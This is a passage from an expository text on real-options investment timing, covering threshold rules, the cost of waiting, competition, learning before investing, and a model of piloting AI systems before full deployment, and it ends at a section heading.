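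All of these rules assume that the investor should act at every value above V* and wait at every value below it. Thijssen notes that the usual method, with value matching and smooth pasting, also assumes this. McDonald and Siegel say they did not prove it, but they argue that being able to decline the project is less useful the further V rises above its cost, so if acting is right at one value, it should be right at all higher ones.

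Dixit and colleagues give a condition for this, which is that a higher V today must make higher values more likely at every later date. They also assume that the discount rate and the process behind V do not change over time. Arkin and Slastnikov (2015), in *Real Options and Threshold Strategies*, show that more is needed. They prove that a threshold is the best possible rule if and only if it meets three requirements:

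- no lower threshold does better;
- smooth pasting holds;
- at every value above the threshold, the expected yearly growth of V in dollars is no more than a year's interest on V − I.

Geometric Brownian motion meets all three at the McDonald-Siegel threshold.

The last requirement can fail, for example, for a drug whose sales take off once enough doctors have heard of it. If the project costs $100 and is currently worth $250, investing now would bring a profit of $150, which would earn $6 a year in interest at a discount rate of 4 percent. If the project's value will grow by $8 a year from there, the investor gains by waiting a little longer. A rule to invest at any value above $200 would therefore be wrong for this project, and the best policy may be to invest at some moderate values but wait at certain higher ones.

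Smooth pasting alone cannot rule out such cases. Arkin and Slastnikov (2015) explain in *Variational View to Optimal Stopping Problems for Diffusion Processes and Threshold Strategies* that the condition finds thresholds at which a small change does not affect the policy's value. Such a threshold may be the best one or the worst in its neighborhood, and some problems have several. The best stopping point may also fail to satisfy the condition, as it does for a process and smooth payoff that Samee (2010) constructs in *On the Principle of Smooth Fit for Killed Diffusions*. An investor whose project does not follow geometric Brownian motion should therefore compare the values of different triggers directly, as in the table for the $100 project, and check whether waiting would be better at any project value above the trigger she chooses.

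## What waiting costs

The holder of a call option on a share that pays no dividend has no reason to exercise early, as Robert Merton proved in 1973. Samuelson (1965), in *Rational Theory of Warrant Pricing*, had criticized earlier writers for ignoring dividends in their theory of warrants, which are call options that a company issues on its own shares. Their theory therefore implied that nobody should convert a warrant before it expires.

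The earlier call option has an exercise price of $50 and six months to run, and the share trades at $58. Suppose the share pays no dividend and money earns 4 percent a year. If the holder exercises on the last day rather than today, she gets the same share, misses no dividends, and earns about $1 of interest on her $50. She can also let the option lapse if the share falls below $50. The option is therefore worth at least $9 or so, while exercising it today brings her $8. Even if she expects the share to fall, she does better by selling the option than by exercising it.

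The same holds for a real project whose forgone-return rate δ is zero. Pindyck concludes that a firm should never invest in such a project, however high its net present value. Suppose a project costs $100 and is worth $1,000, and its whole 4 percent return comes from growth in its value. Building today brings a profit of $900. A commitment to build in ten years is worth $932 today, and one to build in fifty years is worth $986, because the present value of the cost falls while that of the project stays at $1,000. Postponing the project always increases its net present value, so there is no optimal date to build. Any decision rule that values open options and puts no cost on delay can lead to waiting forever.

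### The return that the investor gives up

Most projects pay their owners something. Pindyck's example is an apartment building, whose total return consists of rent and any rise in its price. Someone with an option to buy the building gains from the price rise but receives no rent. The larger the share of the return that comes as rent, the more she loses by holding the option instead of the building.

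The next table shows how this affects a project that costs $100 when the interest rate is 4 percent and the volatility is 0.2. The last column is the income the finished project would earn in a year if its value were at the threshold.

| δ | Expected growth of V | Threshold | Option value when V is $100 | Yearly income at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3% | 6.4I | $60 | $6.40 |
| 0.02 | 2% | 3.4I | $43 | $6.80 |
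| 0.04 | 0% | 2.0I | $25 | $8.00 |
| 0.08 | −4% | 1.4I | $12 | $11.10 |

An investor who waits loses this income, which is $8 a year when δ is 0.04 and V is $200, but saves $4 a year in interest on the $100 she has not yet spent. Still being able to refuse the project is worth the other $4 a year, which equals the curvature term, ½σ²V²F″, in the equation for the option's value. Above $200, the lost income exceeds the two gains combined, so she should invest.

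The estimate of δ matters most when δ is small. Raising δ from 1 to 2 percent nearly halves the threshold, while raising it from 4 to 8 percent lowers the threshold by less than a third. If δ is very large, the option is worth almost nothing when V is below I, and the threshold is close to I. Pindyck notes that the choice is then effectively to invest now or never.

### Waiting for growth without uncertainty

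The thresholds in the first two rows are high partly because the project's value tends to grow. Growth can justify waiting even when the investor knows the future exactly. Suppose V grows at a certain rate α and she discounts at a higher rate ρ. By waiting a year she gains αV in project value, but she gives up a year's interest on the profit she could have had today, which is ρ(V − I). The two are equal at

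V* = ρI/(ρ − α)

This formula applies when α is positive. If V is constant or shrinking and there is no uncertainty, she gains nothing by waiting once V exceeds I.

At a discount rate of 4 percent, the investment threshold is 2I, or twice the project's cost, both for a project with certain growth of 2 percent and for one with no expected growth and a volatility of 0.2. If each project costs $100 and is worth $100 today, each option is worth $25, because of growth in the first case and volatility in the second.

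The owner of the steadily growing project knows she will build in about 35 years, so she could sign a binding contract today to build on that date and lose nothing. If the owner of the volatile project signed such a contract, her expected profit would be zero whatever date she chose. Her entire $25 comes from being able to decide after seeing what happens to V. A project with both the 2 percent growth and the volatility of 0.2 has a threshold of 3.4I, as in the table's second row.

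McDonald and Siegel list two cases in which the textbook rule is valid, zero variance and a value that declines infinitely fast. The growing project shows that zero variance is not enough unless V is also not growing.

McDonald and Siegel also disagree with Pindyck about projects whose value grows faster than the discount rate. In their working paper, they say that the investor would invest immediately, while Pindyck says that she would never invest. Pindyck is right, because she always gains by waiting longer. Suppose a project costs $100 to build, is worth $100 today, and grows in value by 5 percent a year. Building now earns nothing. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the profit from building in ten years is worth about $42 today, and the profit from building in fifty years about $147.

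### Benefits that shrink

Many business opportunities lose value with time. McDonald and Siegel describe a firm that is ahead only because its rivals need time to gear up, and they represent its temporary advantage by giving V a negative growth rate. They also describe an innovator whose product competitors will soon take apart and copy, but there V need not shrink, because demand for the product may grow in the meantime.

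With an interest rate of 2 percent and a variance of 0.02, which is a volatility of about 14 percent, they report these thresholds:

| Expected yearly change in V | Threshold | Option value at break-even, per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00I | 25 cents |
| −5% | 1.20I | 6.3 cents |
| −25% | 1.04I | 1.4 cents |

Their formula gives 1.19 for the second threshold. The interest rate minus the growth rate, δ, is 2, 7 and 27 percent for the three projects. An investor who waits a year on the third project expects to lose a quarter of its value, and only a very good chance of avoiding a bad investment would make up for that.

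McDonald and Siegel emphasize that the threshold for investing stays above the cost, I, even when a project's value, V, is expected to fall quickly. At a volatility of about 32 percent, the threshold is 1.20I for a project expected to lose 25 percent of its value a year. But few firms can estimate the value of a new product to within 20 percent. For an advantage that fades this quickly, an error in estimating V can easily matter more than the difference between investing once V reaches I and waiting until it reaches 1.20I.

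### Why a higher interest rate can raise or lower the threshold

McDonald and Siegel find that a higher interest rate lowers the threshold, while Pindyck finds that it raises the threshold, and both calculations apply the same formula correctly.

When investors need no extra return for risk, the interest rate r equals the project's expected growth rate α plus δ, the rate at which waiting reduces the project's present value. A rise in r must therefore raise α or δ. McDonald and Siegel hold α fixed, so δ rises and waiting costs more. Pindyck holds δ fixed, so α rises. Waiting then reduces the project's present value no faster than before, but it reduces the present value of the investment cost faster, because the investor can earn more on the money in the meantime.

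The table doubles the interest rate for a project that costs $100 and has a volatility of 0.2.

| Case | r | Growth | δ | Threshold | Yearly income at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 4% | 0% | 4% | $200 | $8.00 |
| Growth held fixed | 8% | 0% | 8% | $164 | $13.10 |
| δ held fixed | 8% | 4% | 4% | $278 | $11.10 |

McDonald and Siegel explain that the usual theory of share options holds the dividend rate fixed, so a higher interest rate makes the share price grow faster. They find this less interesting for an investment project, and it is hard to see why a canal's benefits should grow faster because interest rates have gone up. Their own assumption, that a change in the interest rate leaves the growth of benefits unchanged, is better when that growth depends on something else, such as population.

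Their lower threshold is consistent with the ordinary view that higher interest rates discourage investment. The threshold is a value of V, a present value that falls when the discount rate rises and the expected income stays the same. McDonald and Siegel say that they leave this effect out, but the last column includes it. Before the rate rise, the investor should build once the project would earn $8 a year. Afterwards she should wait for $13.10 if growth has not changed, or $11.10 if δ has not, so the higher rate discourages investment in both calculations.

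### The chance of losing the opportunity

An innovator can also lose the whole opportunity at once to a rival's better product. McDonald and Siegel model this as a constant yearly chance h that V drops to zero before the investor acts. (Strictly, h is a continuous rate, so the chance of a loss within a year is slightly smaller.)

They show that the investor should add h to her discount rate and otherwise use the same formula. At an interest rate of 4 percent, a certain $100 next year is worth $96.15 today. If there is a 4 percent chance that she will not get the $100, its expected present value is $92.31. Discounting a certain $100 at 8 percent gives nearly the same amount, $92.59. Over longer periods, the probability that the opportunity still exists shrinks at rate h while present value shrinks at the interest rate, so expected present value shrinks at the sum of the two rates.

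For a project with no expected growth, an interest rate of 4 percent and a volatility of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| h | Threshold | Option value at break-even, per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0I | 25 cents |
| 0.01 | 1.9I | 23 cents |
| 0.04 | 1.6I | 18 cents |
| 0.10 | 1.5I | 14 cents |

Even at the highest rate of loss, where the opportunity lasts ten years on average, the investor should wait until the project is worth about one and a half times its cost. The risk of losing the opportunity is a reason to accept a smaller margin, but a modest risk does not justify investing at break-even.

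These figures assume that the loss is unrelated to V. That may be wrong for a new product, because a market that looks very profitable will attract more competitors. The danger is then greatest when V is high and the investor is close to acting, so she will probably wait too long if she uses a constant h based on the average danger.

They also assume that the investor escapes the danger by building. But as McDonald and Siegel mention, a rival's better product could ruin her after she has launched her own. The danger is a reason to build sooner only if building protects her from it. Suppose the $100 project's income is not expected to grow. Without any danger, she should build once the project would earn $8 a year. If h is 0.04 and the danger ends when she builds, she should build at about $6.60. If the danger continues after she builds, it also halves the present value of the income, so she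 should wait for about $13.10.

Merton found that a call option on a company's shares is worth more if the company might collapse, while McDonald and Siegel found that the right to invest is worth less if V might be lost. The results differ for the same reason as they do for the interest rate. Investors will hold shares that may become worthless only if they expect the price to rise faster while the company survives, and only Merton's calculation includes this faster growth.

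### A known deadline

The investor may know exactly when her right to act will end, as a patent holder does. McDonald and Siegel say that there is usually no formula for this case. She has to start on the last day, when the textbook rule applies, and work backward.

Suppose a project costs $100, its value V is equally likely to rise or fall by 20 percent each year, and money earns 4 percent a year. The investor can act only once a year. If V is $120 one year before the deadline, investing would bring a profit of $20. If she waits, V will be either $144 or $96. That gives her an even chance of making $44, which is worth about $21 today, so she should wait. If V were $125, investing would bring $25 and waiting would be worth about $24, so she should invest.

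The two choices are equally good at about $123. We can use this threshold to find the one a year earlier in the same way, and then the one before that.

| Years until the deadline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 3 | $153 |
| 2 | $143 |
| 1 | $123 |
| 0 | $100 |

An investor's threshold falls as the deadline approaches because there is less time for news to change her mind. Most of the drop comes late, with $43 of it in the last two years. If she uses the no-deadline threshold of $200 until the end, she may let a patent expire on a product that would have earned a good profit.

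If δ is smaller than the interest rate, however, the threshold stays well above the cost until just before the deadline. Suppose δ is 0.01, the interest rate is 4 percent, and the project is worth $300 with a week left. The project would earn $3 a year, while the unspent $100 earns $4. V has almost no chance of falling below $100 in a week, so she gives up only the project's income by waiting, and she should keep the money until the last day. The two amounts are equal when V is $400, which is the value the threshold approaches just before the deadline. With δ at zero, waiting until the last day is always best, which is Merton's result again.

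McDonald and Siegel think ignoring the deadline matters less when V is likely to decline quickly, presumably because the investor would rarely wait until the deadline anyway.

### Rivals who can act first

A competitor may take the opportunity while a firm waits. Suppose two firms could each build the same $100 project, but the market has room for only one. If both plan to wait until V reaches $200, either can get the whole profit by building at $199. The other then has a reason to build at $198, and each keeps having a reason to build earlier than the other until V is close to $100. This race is called *preemption*. According to *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024), most studies of rival investors give each firm a single opportunity like this one, which is enough to show that preemption can greatly reduce the value of waiting.

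Firms in most industries invest repeatedly, and each new factory lowers the price they all receive. Steven Grenadier published an influential model of this in 2002. *Preempting Preemptive Investment* (Novy-Marx, 2009) summarizes the model as showing that competition drastically erodes the value of delay, and that firms invest when net present value is barely above zero.

To put numbers on this, suppose a unit of capacity costs $100 and produces one item a year at no further cost. The interest rate is 4 percent, and as long as nobody adds capacity, the item's price has no expected growth and a volatility of 0.2. Suppose also that buyers take 1.5 percent more when the price falls by 1 percent. The formulas in Novy-Marx's paper then give these thresholds for the price:

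| Number of equal firms | Price at which they add capacity |
|---|---|
| 1 | $24.00 |
| 2 | $12.00 |
| 10 | $8.60 |
| Very many | $8.00 |

A monopolist waits for $24 because new output lowers the price of everything it already sells. If two equal firms share the market, each makes half of the sales and ignores the half of this loss that falls on the other. Each of ten equal firms ignores nearly all of it.

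Even the lowest price in the table, $8, is twice what a simple calculation would require. A unit of capacity costs $100, which is what it would be worth if it earned $4 a year forever. Steg's formula for the competitive threshold still contains the factor β/(β − 1), which is 2 here, so firms wait for $8. At that price a unit is worth exactly $100. It would be worth $200 if the price stayed at $8 forever, but the price can fall, and it cannot rise further because some firm adds capacity whenever it reaches $8.

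Competition has therefore eliminated the profit from waiting, but the firms still wait. Novy-Marx (2003), in *An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, credits John Leahy with noticing that a competitive firm's entry threshold can look like a monopolist's option threshold. Novy-Marx points out that this kind of delay has nothing to do with option value, because the option is worth nothing. A manager who ignored future entry and followed the textbook rule would build at $4. Her unit would be worth only $75 by Steg's formula, so she would lose $25. She should include rivals' future investments in V before she compares it with the cost.

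### How much value competition leaves

The weakness of Grenadier's result for a small number of firms is that each firm chooses its whole investment plan at the start and follows it even if a rival builds far more than expected. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, show that these plans are no longer an equilibrium once firms can respond to each other, because any firm could invest a little sooner and take its rivals' opportunities to grow. They find an equilibrium, which could arise with only two firms, in which the option to delay is worth nothing and all firms follow the simple net-present-value rule.

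Steg shows that this outcome depends on how the firms respond. If both add capacity whenever the price reaches a fixed level, the only equilibrium is the one with no profit. But if both start investing at a lower price whenever the larger firm has grown, a firm that builds extra capacity to get ahead reduces its own future income, so neither has a reason to race. In Steg's equilibrium, the smaller firm catches up, the two then grow together, and their investments earn a positive profit. The firms don't need an agreement, because each firm's response is in its own interest.

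Novy-Marx also finds several equilibria for two firms, with outcomes that range from perfect competition to a shared monopoly, and does not claim to know which equilibrium firms would choose. A firm with one or two close rivals therefore cannot work out how much its option is worth from theory alone. It also needs to know how those rivals have reacted to new capacity in the past.

Another objection is that real competitors are not identical. In a 2003 draft, Novy-Marx argues that competition erodes option values in Grenadier's model because firms can add capacity in tiny amounts at a constant cost per unit. The draft's counterexample, from Sheridan Titman, is the empty lot in a city center. Owners leave such lots empty even though the property business is highly competitive and they could develop the lots at a profit today.

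The owner of an empty lot who is considering a thirty-story office tower faces little competition from the neighbor with a fifteen-story apartment building, because the neighbor would have to demolish the apartments and lose their rent. The neighbor may compete for a later project, such as a sixty-story tower, if the city grows and all the empty lots are gone. In Novy-Marx's model, firms differ in what they would give up to build, and large projects cost more per unit of capacity. Even with infinitely many firms, the options to invest remain valuable and firms pass up some projects with positive net present values.

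These firms may wait even longer than the standard theory recommends. When demand rises, new buildings limit the increase in rents, but when demand falls, the existing buildings remain and nothing limits the drop. Because gains are limited and losses are not, an investor has more reason to wait and see whether demand falls. The published version, Novy-Marx (2007), reports that competition does not reduce the option premium compared with the standard model when both models are fitted to the same observable data.

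The two sets of results apply to different industries. Grenadier's assumptions suit a business in which any firm can add another machine at the going price. Novy-Marx's assumptions suit a business in which expanding means scrapping something that still earns money. The draft gives aircraft as an example. Boeing already sold a jumbo jet, the 747, and a new one would have taken sales from it. Airbus had no jumbo jet, so it could launch one at a lower price than Boeing would have needed, and Boeing's presence gave it little reason to hurry.

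## Waiting in order to learn

An oil company with an undeveloped field does not know future oil prices or how much oil is in the ground. If it waits a year, it will know that year's price, but later prices will be as uncertain as before. The amount of oil is fixed, so once the company learns it, no uncertainty about it remains.

In McDonald and Siegel's model, the project's value V keeps changing, and the investor waits for it to reach a threshold. An investor who is waiting to learn a fixed fact has a threshold for her degree of belief instead. If nothing else about the project changes, waiting has no value once she knows the fact, so she should then invest immediately or not at all.

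In Pindyck's factory example, all the news arrives on one known date. Information about a real project usually arrives gradually or at unpredictable times, so the investor also has to decide when she has enough evidence.

### A product that may be harmful

Suppose a food company can launch a new sweetener, which will bring a profit of G if it is safe and a loss of L if it is harmful. University researchers are already testing the sweetener and will eventually prove any harm, but they never find proof against a safe sweetener. If the sweetener is harmful, proof arrives at a rate λ, so the chance of proof in any short period Δt is about λΔt. At λ = 0.5 per year, proof takes two years on average. The company's discount rate is ρ, and waiting delays the launch but has no other cost.

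Let p be the probability the company assigns to the sweetener being safe, so the odds that it is safe are p/(1 − p). A harmful sweetener goes t years without proof of harm with probability e^(−λt), while a safe one always does. By Bayes' rule, t years without proof of harm multiply the odds by e^(λt). At λ = 0.5, the odds double about every 1.4 years.

In *Balanced Social Learning* (2026), the same kind of news comes from trials. If each trial has a fixed probability of exposing a bad choice, every trial without bad news raises the log odds that the choice is good by the same amount. If that probability is one half, each such trial doubles the odds.

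Launching now is worth pG − (1 − p)L. The company could instead wait for a short time Δt and then launch unless proof has arrived. This has two effects:

- The delay loss is ρ[pG − (1 − p)L]Δt, the interest on the expected profit.
- The information gain is λ(1 − p)LΔt, the chance that proof arrives in time multiplied by the loss it prevents.

The company should launch when the delay loss is at least as large as the information gain, which happens when

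p/(1 − p) ≥ (λ + ρ)L/(ρG)

If no news could arrive, λ would be zero and the company would launch at the break-even odds, L/G. The possibility that proof will arrive multiplies the required odds by (λ + ρ)/ρ.

Suppose G and L are both $100, ρ is 0.05 and λ is 0.5. The company then needs odds of 11 to 1 that the sweetener is safe, or a belief of about 0.92, before it launches. At that belief, launching is worth about $83, so delay costs about $4.17 a year in interest. There is about an 8.3 percent chance that the sweetener is harmful, and if it is, proof would arrive at a rate of 0.5 a year, so waiting also prevents an expected loss of about $4.17 a year.

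### Why looking one step ahead is enough

This calculation looks only one moment ahead, which can be misleading in other problems. In the earlier example of a $100 project with a threshold of $200, an investor who did the same would build at any value above $100, because waiting has a cost and V is very unlikely to fall below $100 in the next moment. She would overlook the chance that V falls below $100 later.

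The sweetener company doesn't have this problem. As long as no proof of harm arrives, its belief that the sweetener is safe can only rise, so the expected loss from a harmful launch shrinks and the interest on the expected profit grows. Once waiting another moment isn't worthwhile, it won't be worthwhile later either. If proof does arrive, the company drops the product and has no decision left to make.

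We can check this by comparing complete plans. The company only has to choose how many years, T, it will wait before launching an unexposed sweetener. The plan's value today is

e^(−ρT)[pG − (1 − p)e^(−λT)L]

If the odds start below the threshold, this value rises with T until the odds reach (λ + ρ)L/(ρG), then falls. The best complete plan therefore has the same threshold as the one-step comparison.

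The shortcut fails if the researchers can only prove that the sweetener is safe. Suppose the company's belief is 0.8 and proof would arrive at a rate of 0.5. Launching now is worth $60. Whatever the company hears in the next moment, it will still expect a profit from launching, so the one-step comparison favors launching now. But launching only after proof arrives is worth about $73, because it avoids every harmful launch. The correct threshold is again 0.92. Below it, the company should wait for proof, however long that takes, because its belief falls for as long as no proof arrives.

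The threshold is also 0.92 if the researchers can prove either fact at the same rate. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (2024) includes signals of this type, where the belief stays constant until it jumps to 0 or 1.

Looking one step ahead may also fail when the payoffs change over time. *Providing Certainty* (2026) considers a version of the sweetener company example in which conclusive bad news can arrive once each period. There, the advantage of waiting can grow over time if learning is slow and discounting is severe, because future information remains valuable while the income an investor gives up each period matters less and less.

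### Faster news and the length of the wait

In the next table, G and L are still $100 and ρ is still 0.05. The odds start even, so launching immediately is worth nothing on average. The waiting times are for a sweetener that the researchers do not expose.

| Rate of proof (λ) | Belief needed to launch | Wait from even odds | Value of the right to launch | Most the company should pay for an immediate, conclusive test |
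|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 13.9 years | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 4.8 years | $35.80 | $14.20 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.9 years | $47.30 | $2.70 |

When news arrives faster, the company requires higher odds before it invests, because a short delay is more likely to prevent a loss. But the odds also rise faster, and in this comparison that effect is larger, so the wait is shorter.

Faster news can lengthen the wait if the company starts with a different belief. A company that starts with a belief of 0.7 should launch at once if λ is 0.05, because it is already confident enough. It should wait about 3.1 years if λ is 0.5, and about nine months if λ is 5.

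The last column compares waiting for free news with paying to learn. A test that revealed the truth immediately would give the company an even chance of earning $100, which is worth $50 before the cost of the test. The company should be willing to pay more for the test when free news arrives more slowly.

These results depend on knowing λ. A company that assumes λ is 0.5 will be 92 percent confident after 4.8 years without proof. But if nobody was testing the sweetener, those years provided no evidence, and the company's belief should still be 50 percent.

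### Noisy evidence

Most evidence falls short of proof. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed *sequential testing*, a method for deciding when to stop collecting such evidence. An inspector examines items from a batch one at a time and decides after each whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue. She tracks how many times more likely her results would be if the batch were good than if it were bad. To keep each type of error to about 5 percent, she stops when this ratio reaches about 19 to 1 in either direction.

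Wald's inspector needs a lower limit because every observation costs money, and at some point the batch is not worth further testing. An investor who learns for free needs only an upper limit, because she loses nothing by continuing to watch and so never has to formally abandon the project.

*Adoption and diffusion of an innovation of uncertain profitability* (Jensen, 1982) treats a firm's decision to adopt a new technology as an optimal stopping problem with learning. Firms in the model have different prior beliefs, which can explain why an innovation spreads gradually even when every firm would profit equally from it and sees the same evidence. With the sweetener's numbers and λ at 0.5, firms with prior beliefs of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 would launch after about 3.1, 4.8 and 6.5 years.

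For evidence that arrives continuously, Tolonen-Weckström (2026), in *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem*, derives a formula for the belief at which to invest. The project is either good or bad, and the investor watches a noisy stream of observations whose average differs between the two cases. The *signal-to-noise ratio* s is the yearly difference between the averages divided by the volatility of the observations. With a discount rate of r, we can rearrange the formula as

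required odds = break-even odds × γ/(γ − 1)

γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/s²)

This is the McDonald-Siegel rule with odds in place of project value, so the investor's belief changes over time instead of the project's value. When r and δ are equal, the formula for β is also the same, except that the McDonald-Siegel version has the volatility σ where this one has s.

Tolonen-Weckström uses a discount rate of 10 percent and a project that breaks even at a belief of 0.5. For three of the signal-to-noise ratios in the paper, the formula gives these thresholds when investing teaches the investor nothing further:

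| Signal-to-noise ratio | Belief needed to invest |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.96 |

As in the sweetener example, an investor who will soon know much more should require more confidence before investing now. But she can't use the one-step comparison here, because noisy evidence can lower her belief as well as raise it. Looking only one step ahead, she would invest at any belief above 0.5.

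### Not knowing how fast profits will grow

An investor may wait for better conditions and for information at the same time. *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (Gierens and Neumann, 2025) studies a project whose yearly profit follows geometric Brownian motion with one of two growth rates. The investor sees the current profit level before she invests, but she has to infer the growth rate from how profit changes over time.

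Gierens and Neumann's numerical examples use a discount rate of 5 percent, a cost of $100 and a higher growth rate of 3 percent. If the lower growth rate is zero and volatility is 0.2, an investor who knows that growth is 3 percent should invest once the profit reaches $7.70 a year, while one who knows that growth is zero should wait until the profit reaches $9.30. Gierens and Neumann prove that the threshold for an investor who doesn't know the growth rate lies between these values and falls as she becomes more confident of high growth.

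At even odds, their lower bound implies that this threshold is at least $8.60. If she assumed average growth of 1.5 percent and used the usual formula, she would invest at $8.40, which is too soon.

Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, in *Investment timing under incomplete information* (2003; final version 2005), find that the threshold moves the other way, rising as the investor becomes more confident of high growth. Their investor also doesn't know the growth rate, but on investing she receives a single payment equal to the project's current value. With the same numbers, the threshold would be $186 if she knew that growth was zero and $385 if she knew it was 3 percent.

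The two results are consistent. A profit of $9.30 that never grows is worth $186, and a profit of $7.70 that grows by 3 percent a year is worth $385. In both models, high growth is a reason to wait for a higher project value. But Gierens and Neumann measure the threshold in current profits, and a project with high growth reaches a given value while its profits are still low.

In both models, the right decision also depends on how the project reached its current level. A rapid rise suggests high growth, which gives an investor who will receive a single payment a reason to wait longer, and one who will receive all the later profits a reason to invest at a lower profit level.

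Décamps and colleagues also find that the investor is always better off with an uncertain growth rate than with a known rate equal to the average, because she can wait longer to invest if growth turns out to be high. However, the value of her option doesn't always rise with volatility. One likely reason is that volatility makes the growth rate harder to detect.

Growth rates can be extremely hard to detect. If the true rate is either zero or 3 percent and volatility is 0.2, the signal-to-noise ratio is only 0.15. An investor who starts out thinking the two rates equally likely would have to wait about 195 years, and even at that point would have only a 50 percent chance of holding odds of 9 to 1 or better in favor of the true rate. Investors with only past profits to go on should not expect to learn much about the growth rate within a normal planning period.

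Not knowing the growth rate may cost the investor little. Gierens and Neumann calculate how much more the opportunity would be worth if she knew the true rate from the start. In their numerical experiments, the difference was generally less than 10 percent of the project's cost. It was largest for intermediate beliefs and fell to zero once profits were high enough to justify investing at either growth rate. These results cover only the parameter values they tried and a project that is eventually worth building at either rate. Information can be worth much more when the project may be a permanent loss, as with the sweetener.

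### When only investors can learn

In the cases discussed so far, investors get all their new information by waiting, before they put any money into the project. Sometimes, though, an investor has to put money in before she can learn anything important about it.

Suppose a company is either good, so that buying all of it brings a profit of $100, or bad, so that buying all of it loses $100. Outsiders can learn nothing more, but anyone who buys a tenth of the company immediately finds out which it is. If a buyer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the company is good, buying all of it has an expected loss of $20. Buying a tenth has an expected loss of $2, but it gives her a 40 percent chance of earning $90 on the rest, which is worth $36. She should therefore buy the first tenth even though she expects to lose money on it. Buying the first tenth is worthwhile whenever she thinks the chance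 that the company is good is above about 9 percent.

Tolonen-Weckström studies a gradual version of this. An investor buys a project in ten equal parts, and each of the first nine purchases gives her access to past records that she can use to decide on the next. A company's records might reveal intellectual property or goodwill that its public accounts leave out. No purchase follows the tenth, so its threshold is 0.74 however many records the earlier purchases reveal. The earlier thresholds are no higher, and can be much lower. When the ten purchases together correspond to ten years of extra observations, the thresholds for the first three are below the break-even belief of 0.5.

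The investor can learn by watching if outsiders can observe the project clearly. But buying is a better way to learn when their observations are noisy, and Tolonen-Weckström's thresholds are then lower.

In *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature*, Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024) assume that a larger investment gives the investor clearer observations from then on, rather than access to past records. A firm that installs more wind turbines learns more about energy output and maintenance costs, and a larger stake in a start-up may bring access to board meetings. Under certain conditions on how fast learning improves with the amount invested, the best strategy is to invest gradually. The investor adds to her stake only when her belief reaches a new high, and she can't withdraw what she has already invested.

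When many people can learn from one investor's experience, each would prefer that someone else invest first. *Gradual Learning from Incremental Actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2024) models the adoption of a new technology by many users, whose experience gradually becomes public. Each adoption speeds up learning for everyone, but the adopter gives up the option value of waiting. Users ignore the value of the information they create for others, so their decisions differ from what would be best for the group. In the extreme case, nobody adopts because everyone is waiting for evidence that only users can produce.

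Frick and Ishii (2024), in *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners*, study consumers who recognize the value of waiting for information. They show that differences in how these consumers learn from each other lead to observable differences in the adoption of an innovation over time. Consumers who are slow to adopt a product may therefore be waiting for news about it, rather than expecting it to be bad.

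### Piloting an AI system before deploying it

Firms considering AI systems can deploy now, wait for better systems, or run a small pilot. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) compares these choices in a two-date model.

A firm's income from AI in each period is its own capability multiplied by the quality of the AI it uses. In Tewari's baseline example, the firm's capability is 0.8 and the quality of today's best AI is 1. Full deployment has a sunk cost of 2. Next period's AI will be better, but nobody knows by how much. The firm's choices are as follows:

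- If it deploys now, it earns 0.8 immediately and its capability rises to 1.0. Its installed system captures only part of the later improvement in AI.
- If it waits, it sees next period's AI and deploys only if that is profitable.
- If it runs a pilot, it pays 0.12 and earns no operating income, but its capability rises to 1.2. It then sees next period's AI and decides whether to deploy.

Tewari reports these values for the three choices, with next period's income discounted by 5 percent:

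| Expected quality of next period's AI | Share of the improvement that an installed system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

The pilot helps because it makes later deployment profitable in more cases. After a pilot, a firm can recover the cost of 2 with AI of quality about 1.67, rather than the 2.5 it would need if it had only waited. When the expected quality is 1.8, this advantage is worth about 0.22 today, so a pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than that. When the expected quality is 1.4, the advantage is worth only about 0.02, which is too little to justify the pilot.

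Faster progress in AI can also make immediate deployment less attractive relative to the alternatives. With Tewari's numbers, deploying now is best at an expected quality of 1.8 if the installed system captures at least 48 percent of the improvement. At an expected quality of 2.4, it has to capture about 73 percent. But the required share doesn't always rise with expected quality, since it is about 66 percent at 1.4.

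As in the standard theory, greater uncertainty about next period's AI raises the value of waiting. It also raises the value of running a pilot, but not the value of deploying now, which depends only on expected quality.

These numbers are Tewari's illustrations of the different cases, not estimates from real firms. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an AI-focused investment firm, and discloses that the firm may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect. Some assumptions also favor one choice over another. A firm that deploys early can't pay for a new system later, however much AI improves, which counts against deploying early. But building a system that can absorb later improvements costs nothing extra, and a firm that deploys late earns only one period's income, both of which favor deploying now.

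The most important limitation is that the pilot doesn't show whether AI suits the firm's work. It adds a known amount of capability, and the firm learns only the quality of next period's AI, which it would also learn by waiting. Tewari acknowledges that real pilots have uncertain results and may show whether a use is viable, which would give firms another reason to run them.

The two benefits require different pilots. To build capability, a firm should work on things that will still be useful after it changes models, such as preparing its data and learning how to evaluate output. To gain information, it should test whatever is most likely to make deployment a mistake. The information is worth its cost only if some possible result would change the firm's decision. For this reason, it is useful in both kinds of pilot to follow Tewari's advice and decide in advance which results will lead to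 deployment and which to abandonment.

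## Choosing between projects, undoing them and building in stages

The rules so far apply to an investor with one project, which she must build all at once and can never undo. In practice, she may have two designs for the same site, or be able to sell or close the project later, or stop halfway through building it. Each of these changes when she should act, and some can make uncertainty a reason to start sooner.

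### Two power plants for one site

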